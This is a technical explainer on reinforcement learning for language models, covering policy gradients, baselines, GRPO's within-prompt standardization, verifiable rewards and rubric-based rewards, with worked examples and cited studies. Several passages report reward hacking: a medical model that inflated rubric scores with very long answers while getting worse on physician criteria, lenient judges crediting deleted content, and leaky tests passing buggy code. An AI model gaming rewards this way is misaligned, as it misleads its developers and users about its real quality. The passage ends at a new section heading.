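# Correctness and rubric rewards in reinforcement learning, and why they are standardized within each prompt

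## How does reinforcement learning turn a score into a change in the model?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a question, some procedure scores them, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers apply reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from it.

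The scores come from several sources. One is a reward model, a network trained on human choices to predict which of two answers people would prefer. For tasks with a checkable result, developers often use a verifiable reward instead. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against its tests, and returns 1 or 0. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where no check exists, developers can use a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria. A judge, itself a language model, marks each criterion, so an answer that meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.7.

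Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and its variants are among the most widely used algorithms for this kind of training. GRPO converts each answer's score into a value relative to the scores of the other answers to the same question before using it to update the model. The original score, such as 1 or 0.7, has a meaning that does not depend on those other answers.

### The objective and its gradient

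Call the question a prompt, x, and one complete answer sampled from the model a rollout, y. The model writes a rollout token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The product of those probabilities is π(y|x), the chance that the model gives exactly this answer. The reward r(x, y) usually arrives once, at the end. The goal, in the formulation of Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

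J = E[r(x, y)]

The average covers the prompts in the training data and the rollouts the current model would produce for each. If the reward is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 otherwise, the average for a single prompt is its pass rate p, the probability that a rollout is correct, and J is the mean pass rate over all prompts.

To raise J, the training program needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters increases J fastest. The difficulty is that the parameters do not appear in the score. A checker returns the same result for a given string whichever model wrote it. What the parameters control is how often the model writes that string. For one prompt, then, the gradient of J is the sum over all possible answers of r(x, y) ∇π(y|x). Nobody can list all possible answers, but the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate:

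∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)]

This is the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm built on it is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. The factor ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout y more likely, and the reward sets how strongly to move that way. In *Lecture 3* of a course on this stage of training, Lambert reads the first factor as identifying the action and the second as measuring how good it was. The program samples some rollouts, scores them, averages the products of the two factors and takes a small step in the resulting direction. It doesn't need to differentiate the scorer, so a test suite or a proof checker can serve as one. Lambert points out that the same algorithms run on reward models and on verifiers, and that only the source of the reward changes.

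### Subtracting a baseline

With rewards of 1 and 0, this formula never directly lowers a wrong answer's probability. It multiplies the wrong answer's gradient by zero, so wrong answers lose probability only because correct ones gain it. If the same checker returned 11 for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one, the formula would act strongly to raise the probability of every sampled rollout, and slightly more strongly for the correct ones. The two scorings give the same gradient when averaged over infinitely many samples, but they behave very differently over a handful.

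The remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from the reward first:

∇J = E[(r − b) ∇ log π(y|x)]

The adjusted reward r − b is the advantage. A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If b does not depend on the sampled answer, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient exactly where it was, because the extra term vanishes:

E[b ∇ log π(y|x)] = b Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = b Σ ∇π(y|x)

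= b ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers, whose probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The proof requires b to be the same for every y, because otherwise b could not move outside the sum. But b may differ from prompt to prompt. As Han and Hu note, it may even depend on other rollouts for the same prompt, because those are drawn independently.

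Subtracting a baseline b from each score leaves the average gradient unchanged but can reduce its noise. Suppose a toy model has one parameter and two possible answers, A and B, each currently with probability one half. Raising the parameter favours A, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A scores 11 and B scores 10, a single sample contributes either 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 or 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is 0.25, which correctly favours A slightly. But each sample differs from that average by 5.25, so it would take about 440 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.25. With b = 10.5, both possible samples contribute exactly 0.25. In real models, a baseline reduces noise by the same mechanism but never removes it completely.

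*Cord* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, gives an extreme case. Its trained policy draws n numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If all K rollouts in a group earn the same reward c, the rewards carry no information about which rollout was better, and the expected gradient is zero. But the raw estimate of the gradient has an expected squared size of c²n/(Kσ²), so it grows with c². Subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts as a baseline removes this noise completely.

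The natural choice for the baseline b is the expected reward on the prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard near-optimal choice for reducing variance. For a right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward is the pass rate. If the model solves a prompt nine times in ten, a correct rollout has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.9.

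Large systems usually generate rollouts with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens even when the parameters are identical. The training program corrects for this by weighting samples with the ratio of the two probabilities, and it commonly truncates or clips the weights to keep them from becoming too large. Han and Hu show that after this clipping, adding a constant to every reward changes the weighted gradient. The baseline identity is therefore exact when the rollouts come from the model being trained or the weights are not truncated or clipped, but it is only approximate in many real systems.

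### A critic or a group mean

The training program has to estimate the expected reward on a prompt because it isn't known in advance. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on, does this by training a critic, a second network that predicts the future reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The critic learns by regression on the rewards that rollouts earn. Because it makes a prediction at every token, PPO can compute a separate advantage for each one.

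*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, notes that the critic is typically about as large as the model being trained. The paper adds that when only the last token receives a reward, it may be hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token. Choi and colleagues estimate that the critic roughly doubles both memory use and the computation needed for optimization.

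GRPO samples more rollouts instead of training a second network as a critic. For each prompt, the model generates a group of G rollouts, and their mean reward is the baseline. The baseline is therefore lower for harder prompts. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64.

This has a cost too, since rollouts spent on one prompt are not available for others. For a batch of B rollouts with m per prompt, Choi and colleagues derive the covariance of the gradient estimate as

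(Σw + m Σb) / B

where Σw is the variation between rollouts for the same prompt and Σb the variation between prompts. Only the second term grows with m. They tested the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter model from the OLMo family, comparing one rollout from each of B prompts with eight rollouts from each of B/8 prompts. The eight-rollout batches gave noisier gradients every time, and the gap widened when the training data mixed several domains. Both arms used baselines from separate, precomputed rollouts, so the test isolates the cost of repetition. It does not credit GRPO with the thing repetition is for, which is having a baseline at all.

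The group mean also violates the condition in the proof because it includes the reward of the rollout being evaluated, but this does little harm. Han and Hu compare it with the leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts, which does satisfy the condition. The two gradient estimates differ only by the fixed factor (G − 1)/G, which is equivalent to rescaling the learning rate.

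### GRPO's advantage

GRPO does not stop at subtracting the mean. It also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Subtracting the group mean from each reward is called centering. Centering the rewards and then dividing by the group's standard deviation is called standardization, the same operation that turns exam marks into z-scores. For example, if a group of four rollouts has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

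| Rollout | Reward | Minus mean of the other three | Minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.67 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.67 | +0.5 | +1 |

(Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator gives ±0.87 in the last column.) Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so the update raises the probability of all the tokens in rollouts 1 and 4 and lowers that of all the tokens in rollouts 2 and 3, including any good steps in the failed attempts. GRPO keeps a safeguard from PPO called clipping, which sets a token's gradient to zero once the update has moved its probability by more than a set fraction, typically 10 to 20 percent, in the direction given by the sign of the advantage.

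The two-line proof covers the subtraction but not the division, so Niu, He and colleagues (2026) write the divisor as an optional factor in *From Absolute to Relative*. Some later variants set it to 1.

### Scores without a zero

For one kind of score, at least, the subtraction throws away nothing that the scorer's training had pinned down. Reward models usually learn from comparisons: annotators see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952, links the choice to a difference of scores:

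P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any difference to a probability between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes training as minimizing the negative logarithm of this probability over all the annotators' choices.

If two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted preference for the higher-scoring one is 82 percent. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same prediction. Adding any constant c(x) to every score for a prompt leaves the training loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. More comparisons of this kind therefore cannot determine c(x), which can differ for every prompt. If an answer about tax law scores 3 and a poem scores 1, the training loss gives no basis for ranking the tax answer above the poem.

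Preference comparisons cannot determine a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, calls this a well-known under-specification. It also shows that rewards differing only by such a constant lead to the same optimal model when training maximizes reward while keeping the model close to a reference version. Similarly, the baseline identity shows that adding the constant does not change the expected policy gradient.

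Comparison training determines the size of a one-point difference but not where zero lies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of one point always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring answer. Doubling every score would therefore change the loss, because the gap of 1.5 would become 3 and the predicted probability would rise from 82 to 95 percent.

Training a reward model to predict human ratings penalizes it for getting a prompt's mean score wrong. In *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) split the model's squared error into two parts. The first measures errors in the differences between answers to the same prompt, and the second is the squared difference between the model's mean score on the prompt and the mean human rating. They then trained otherwise identical models with and without the second part, on answers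 that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and had each model pick the top 30 percent of a pool of answers to 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with the second part picked answers rated 0.118 points higher on average. The model trained without it was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, ordering 76.1 percent of pairs correctly compared with 75.3 percent.

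The part of a score that all the answers to a prompt share can carry real information about quality, even when the loss doesn't require it to. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took three reward models trained on pairwise preferences and subtracted from each score the model's average on reference answers to the same prompt. The answers selected using these adjusted scores were worse by 0.15 to 0.33 points. Presumably a network that has to score many prompts with the same parameters learns something about overall quality, though the comparison loss doesn't guarantee it. These experiments concern choosing data, where answers to different prompts compete with one another, whereas a GRPO group compares only answers to the same prompt.

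### Anchored scores

An anchored score, by contrast, has a zero and a unit set by a stated standard, so it does not depend on the other rollouts. In a correctness check, for example, 0 means the answer failed and 1 means it passed. A rubric score of 0.7 means the answer met criteria carrying 70 percent of the total weight, even if every other rollout in the group scored 0.9.

The anchor has two parts, a level and a unit. The level is how high a group's scores are overall, and adding a constant to every score changes it. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 have a lower level than rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0, because half the rollouts passed in the first group and three quarters passed in the second. The unit is how much a one-point difference in score counts, and multiplying every score by a constant changes it. On a correctness check, one point is the difference between wrong and right. On a rubric with ten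 equal criteria, each criterion is worth a tenth of a point, whether or not the other rollouts met it.

GRPO's advantages don't depend on the level or the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 101, 100, 100, 101 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 1, and so do rewards of 10, 0, 0, 10. Ignoring the level is reasonable for a reward model trained on comparisons, because its scores include an arbitrary constant. Shao and colleagues remark that the group-relative calculation "aligns well with the comparative nature of rewards models". Niu and colleagues see a mismatch between absolute scores and an algorithm that depends on differences within the group, and they propose turning the scores into rankings to resolve it. Unlike those reward models, a correctness check has no arbitrary constant. Its zero means that the answer is wrong, whatever the prompt, but GRPO treats that zero as arbitrary.

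## How do correctness checks and checklists produce scores with a fixed meaning?

A correctness check uses a verifier, a program that applies the same test to every rollout. What a score of 1 shows about a rollout depends on the test.

### Verifiers for four kinds of task

In mathematics, the verifier first has to find the final answer in the rollout. For simple word problems, it can take the last number in the text. Harder problems have fractions or algebraic expressions as answers, so the verifier also has to treat equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same. Otherwise, it gives a correct rollout a score of 0.

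For code, each test pairs an input with the output the program should produce. For formal proofs, the model writes its argument in a language such as Lean, in which every step has an exact logical meaning. A proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. For instruction following, developers pick instructions that a short program can check, such as "use fewer than 200 words" or "do not use commas".

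| Task | A 1 establishes that | It leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | the final answer matches the stored one | the reasoning is sound |
| Code | the program passes every supplied test | it works on other inputs |
| Formal proof | the formal statement is a theorem | that statement captures the original problem |
| Instruction following | the rollout obeys the constraint | the rest of the answer is any good |

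A score of 0 often establishes less than a score of 1. For example, when a proof checker rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true, and another proof may work.

### Tülu 3 and the name RLVR

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave this kind of training its name. Tülu 3 is a family of language models whose developers published the data, code and training recipe along with the models. Earlier researchers had already trained models on answer checks for mathematics, and Lambert and colleagues present their method as a simpler form of existing ones. They took the usual objective for training on human preferences and replaced the reward model with a verifier v:

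maximize E[v(x, y) − β KL], where v = 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise

The KL term is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from, and β sets the size of the penalty. The reward of 10 for a correct answer was chosen after pilot experiments and not tuned further. Its size matters because the penalty is subtracted from the reward. If a correct answer earned 1 instead, β would have to be ten times smaller to keep the same balance between reward and penalty.

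Lambert and colleagues trained with PPO, so a critic supplied the baseline. They also standardized the advantages, as PPO implementations commonly do, but across a whole batch of different prompts rather than within each prompt.

Their training set had about 30,000 prompts from three sources: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and instructions with checkable constraints in the style of the IFEval benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval. The researchers used MATH and IFEval results to choose which version of this model to release, so those two gains may be slightly overstated. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less than one point on MATH and IFEval and stayed at 93.5 percent on GSM8K.

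Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's gave worse results on GSM8K than using the verifier alone, and it seemed to make training noisier.

### From one check to a checklist

Most requests have no single result that a program can check. Rubrics come from educational assessment, where teachers have long faced the same problem with essays. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of detail in rubrics. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives separate scores for several aspects of quality, and an atomic rubric breaks the standard into yes-or-no statements. Rubric rewards usually use yes-or-no statements.

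Researchers first used such checklists to test finished models. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used checklists like these as the reward during training.

The first step is to write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. They gave the models each question with a reference answer and told them to write 7 to 20 items that a judge could mark without outside knowledge. Each item had to be categorized as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, where a pitfall is a common mistake or omission.

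The second step is to set the weights. The rubric writer proposed a number for each item, but training used one weight per category: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Pitfalls are phrased positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so a rollout earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

One question in the medical set is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical amount). The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows five of the rubric's seven items, shortened, with marks for an imaginary rollout that applies the formula and explains the need for caution but never names the safer dose.

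| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the patient's base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

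The third step is judging. In what the authors call explicit aggregation, a judge decides on each criterion separately. Write cⱼ = 1 if the rollout meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ for the criterion's weight. The reward is the share of the total weight that the rollout earned:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ = (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3.9 = 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67

Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total weight because doing so "makes rewards comparable across prompts that differ in rubric count or weights". Otherwise, a rollout for a prompt with twenty criteria could score several times as high as one for a prompt with seven. After the division, every rubric score ranges from 0, when the rollout meets no criterion, to 1, when it meets them all. A score of 0.67 may still not reflect the same quality on two different prompts.

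The division also makes each item worth less in a longer list. An Essential item is worth 0.26 points in the five-item rubric above, but 0.19 in the full rubric, which has two more Important items.

RLVR is the special case with one criterion of weight 1.

Unlike the score from a single check, a checklist score doesn't show which criteria a rollout met, only what share of the total weight it earned. A rollout that names the right dose but skips the formula would also score 0.67. A rollout that misses both essential items but meets the other three scores 1.9/3.9, or 0.49, even though the instructions to the medical rubric writer define an essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid.

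### Letting the judge do the sum

Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole rubric at once and gives the rollout a single rating from 1 to 10. The training program rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can mark an answer down heavily for one fatal error.

The meaning of an implicit score is also fixed, but less firmly. Anyone can recompute an explicit score of 0.7 from the judge's marks, but an implicit 7 out of 10 means only that this judge chose 7 when given this rubric and these instructions.

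Implicit aggregation nevertheless gave the best results overall. The authors conclude that fixed weighted sums offer more control and are easier to interpret but "can be brittle", and they leave the choice to practitioners.

### What the first experiments found

The training runs all started from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The main baseline was a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a rubric. Over that baseline, the best rubric method improved the HealthBench score by up to 31 percent in relative terms, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7 percent.

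GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in this comparison, so part of the larger gain may come from the model learning what this judge rewards. The multiple-choice questions have fixed answers, so the smaller gain on them is better evidence of real improvement.

A second experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. All the rubric rewards in this table used implicit aggregation.

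| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Simple rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement comes from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge without a rubric adds 7.8 points, a rubric written without it adds 8.1, and the two together add 12.0. The weakest rubric method beats rating against a reference answer by only 0.3 points in the table, though Gunjal and colleagues describe it as significantly better. Rubrics from HealthBench's clinicians did no better than model-written ones based on a reference answer.

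The category labels mattered little. A model trained with full rubrics scored 37.2 percent, and one trained without the labels scored 38.8. Removing the pitfalls from the full rubrics did not change the score, while keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9. A difference of one or two points probably means little here, since training with rubrics from the same generator, also based on reference answers, gave 35.9 in the earlier comparison.

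### Penalties and vetoes

The rubric writer in *Rubrics as Rewards* gave pitfalls weights of −1 or −2, and using those weights directly in the formula could produce scores above 1. In the full bicarbonate rubric, the positive weights add up to 22 and the one pitfall has a weight of −1, so the weights sum to 21. A perfect rollout earns 22 points, so its score would be 22/21, or about 1.05.

Several later papers keep the negative weights in the numerator but divide by the positive weights alone. A perfect rollout then scores exactly 1, and each mistake subtracts points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a version of this formula as the standard choice, with results below 0 raised to 0. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source program for rubric scoring, uses the same rule, except that when a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls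 with each mistake. *RAR^2* (2026) also divides by the positive weights but allows scores below 0. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) counts avoided mistakes as fulfilled criteria and then subtracts the total weight of all the negative criteria, which gives the same formula.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for every mistake avoided and divide by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. This has the same effect as phrasing the pitfalls positively. Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 10 points and one penalty worth 5:

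| Rollout | Divide by positive weight | Credit avoided mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Meets everything, avoids the mistake | 1 | 1 |
| Meets everything, makes the mistake | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Meets nothing, avoids the mistake | 0 | 0.33 |
| Meets nothing, makes the mistake | −0.5, or 0 after clipping | 0 |

An empty answer scores 0 under one rule and a third of the marks under the other. Without clipping, the two rules always rank the rollouts for a prompt in the same order. Their scores differ only in level and unit, and standardization later removes both differences. Clipping loses information, because an answer with three serious mistakes can score the same 0 as an answer with one. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, uses another scale, from −1 to 1.

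All these formulas let a response make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the damage this can do in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics with the standard weighted sum. The model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision for the patient right. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that prompt.

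The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into a few groups, and an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels that credit. This raised the score on the case-specific criteria to 35.0 and the score on the separate physician criteria to 36.8, which is still well below the untrained model's score on the physician criteria.

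In other methods, failing certain criteria cancels credit earned elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails an essential criterion, or if it only partly satisfies two of them. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, falling into a pitfall cancels the credit for the positive criteria and for the final answer. An answer can therefore score 0 because of one disqualifying error, even if it met nearly all the criteria.

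### How reliable are the judge's marks?

A rubric defines each criterion, but the score used in training also depends on the judge that applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models, using answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on about 92 percent of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed on 82.9 percent in medicine and 75.8 percent in science. It tended to be more lenient than the majority. In science, it gave credit that the majority refused on 19.8 percent of criteria, and refused credit that the majority gave on only 4.4 percent. These figures measure agreement with stronger judges, not accuracy, because the three frontier models can also be wrong.

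Fan and Yoon tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 rollouts that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

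The same judge can also give the same answer different marks. *RAR^2* had a judge mark each answer several times and found that more than 40 percent of the rubric signals on HealthBench were unstable. Its method replaces the yes-or-no mark with the average of the repeated marks, so cⱼ can be a fraction. It then drops criteria on which the answers probably differ by no more than the judge's remaining noise. A simpler way to remove the randomness is to have the judge always choose its most probable next token, but this lowered its agreement with human experts by more than 15 percent.

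These errors weaken the link between the score and the written standard, but they don't make the score depend on the other rollouts.

### The spread of rubric training

By the time Gunjal and colleagues published their paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026, rubric training had spread well beyond medicine and science. Shan and Shao (2026) list 19 methods, including some precursors, in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Several train agents for multi-step tasks, and others train models that work with images or speech. One method for spoken dialogue checks whether the model keeps to its assigned persona and remembers instructions from earlier in the conversation.

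Large developers also use rubrics. Shan and Shao's survey cites the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese companies. The DeepSeek-V4 report describes rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify, and the GLM-5 report lists criteria such as creativity and coherence for chat and role-play. According to the survey, developers often document these practices only partly. Chen and colleagues describe models that write and revise their own rubrics as they train.

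HealthBench is now used for training as well as testing. The *RAR^2* experiments used 4,000 of its conversations for training and 1,000 for testing, along with expert-written rubrics for law and finance.

Small experiments are now cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch paid roughly $12 for the judge when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 50 steps on prompts with about seven criteria each. The average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. But they picked the best of ten checkpoints using those same prompts. With new answers and a different judge, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

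Nine of the 19 methods in Shan and Shao's table use GRPO or an extension of it. In standard GRPO, the training program divides each score by the rubric's total weight to put every prompt on the same scale from 0 to 1, then rescales the scores again within each group.

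## Does the same score mean the same thing on two different prompts?

Like Gunjal and colleagues, *RAR²* describes rubric scores on this shared scale as comparable across prompts. But a shared range doesn't guarantee that equal scores mean the same thing, since two exams marked out of 100 can differ greatly in difficulty.

Equal scores on two prompts can be comparable in three senses. They may stand for the same claim about each rollout, such as "the final answer is correct". They may also reflect work of the same quality, or be worth the same to the people who train or use the model. A right-or-wrong check guarantees only the first sense.

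### What two correct answers have in common

A rollout in which a model correctly multiplies 7 by 8 scores 1, and so does one in which it solves a competition problem. Both scores mean that the final answer matches the stored one, though the quality of the work is very different. Even on problems of similar difficulty, a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a guess at a seven-digit number is almost never right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, adds that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the developer wanted to reward valid reasoning.

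The answer check doesn't determine how much a correct answer is worth on each prompt either. The developer chooses that through the training objective J, which averages the scores over all prompts, so one more correct answer counts equally on every prompt. Another developer might use the same answer check but give more weight to hard problems or to users' most common requests.

For code, even the meaning of a passing score depends on the tests. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about 3 tests per task, and an extended version called MBPP+ has about 105, so passing every test in the original is much weaker evidence that a program is correct. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used GRPO to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these tasks, with the original tests setting the reward in one arm and the extra tests in the other. Before training, Zhang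 flagged the tasks whose original tests accepted programs that failed the extra ones. With the original tests as the reward, the share of false positives was 43.8 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks than on the clean ones. An audit of all 2,821 false positives confirmed real bugs in about 48 percent of them.

### Scores between the endpoints

A rubric score of 0 means a rollout met none of the criteria, and a score of 1 means it met all of them, but a score in between doesn't show which ones it met. The criteria also vary in difficulty from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.6 is harder to reach on some prompts than on others.

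The number of criteria in a rubric matters too. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, argue that meeting 17 of 18 criteria on a complex question is a much greater achievement than meeting 5 of 5 on a simple one. With equal weights, the usual fraction of criteria met is 0.94 for the first and 1 for the second. Their 14-billion-parameter model, trained with a reward that includes a bonus for longer rubrics, reached 50.2 percent accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions, compared with 39.6 percent for the weighted sum from *Rubrics as Rewards*. This doesn't show that the bonus made scores comparable across prompts, because GRPO's division cancels any factor shared by every rollout on a prompt. The bonus can only have helped by changing the spacing of scores within each prompt.

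Careless rubric writing makes scores even less comparable across prompts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes "phantom criteria", requirements that a model adds to a rubric although the task never stated them. If a rubric has five real criteria and one phantom, all equally weighted, an agent that does everything the user asked scores only 0.83. When criteria depend on one another, an agent can also lose points several times for one mistake. For example, an agent that books the wrong flight may also fail the items on price, date and airline.

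Rewarding a program for the fraction of unit tests it passes, as some developers do, has the same weakness. One test is worth a third of a point on a task with three tests and less than a hundredth of a point on a task with 105.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Examiners have a statistical tool for questions of unequal difficulty, called item response theory. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics and call the method Rubric Response Theory (RRT). It assumes that each rollout has a single underlying quality z, and that every criterion becomes more likely to be met as z rises. For criterion j,

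P(met) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The criterion's difficulty, bⱼ, is the quality at which a rollout has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The criterion's discrimination, aⱼ, sets how steeply that chance rises with quality near bⱼ.

Take two imaginary rubrics with five equally weighted criteria each, all with a discrimination of 1:

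| Rubric | Expected score of a rollout with z = 0 | Quality needed for an expected score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Five easy criteria (b = −1) | 0.84 | −0.75 |
| Five hard criteria (b = 1) | 0.16 | 1.25 |

The same score can require very different quality on different prompts. How much a score rises when quality improves also depends on each criterion's discrimination, a. If quality rises from half a point below a criterion's difficulty to half a point above it, the chance of meeting the criterion goes from 16 to 84 percent when a = 2, but only from 40 to 60 percent when a = 0.5. A gain of 0.1 in the rubric score can therefore reflect a small improvement on one prompt and a large one on another.

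The table assumes that both rubrics share one quality scale, whereas Yazdani and colleagues define quality separately for each rubric. Their model explains why equal fractions can reflect unequal quality, but it doesn't provide a common scale for all prompts.

RRT replaces the sum of points with an estimate of z. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion, and the training program keeps updating this network with the judge's latest marks. The program then finds the value of z that best explains the pattern of marks, starting from the assumption that z is normally distributed around 0.

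For example, suppose there are three criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1. One rollout fails only the hardest criterion and another fails only the easiest, so both have a points score of 0.67. With a variance of 1 in the starting assumption, RRT gives the first 0.34 and the second 0.25. The second gets less because a good answer would rarely fail the easiest criterion.

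In the main experiment, Yazdani and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on four rubric datasets. With the usual points as the reward, GRPO produced answers that met 73.4 percent of criteria on average. RRT raised this by 1.7 percentage points. The gains were 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hard and very hard criteria in the medical and science datasets.

The evidence for a general improvement is weak. Each condition had one training run, and on two other base models RRT's average differed from GRPO's by only −0.2 and +0.1 points. The network's predicted difficulties correlated only moderately with the observed ones (0.38 to 0.48). When the researchers took difficulties from observed pass rates and gave every criterion the same discrimination, most of the advantage over GRPO disappeared. GRPO standardizes RRT's rewards within each prompt too, so any gain comes from distinguishing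 rollouts on the same prompt, not from comparing prompts.

### Different rubric writers, different judges

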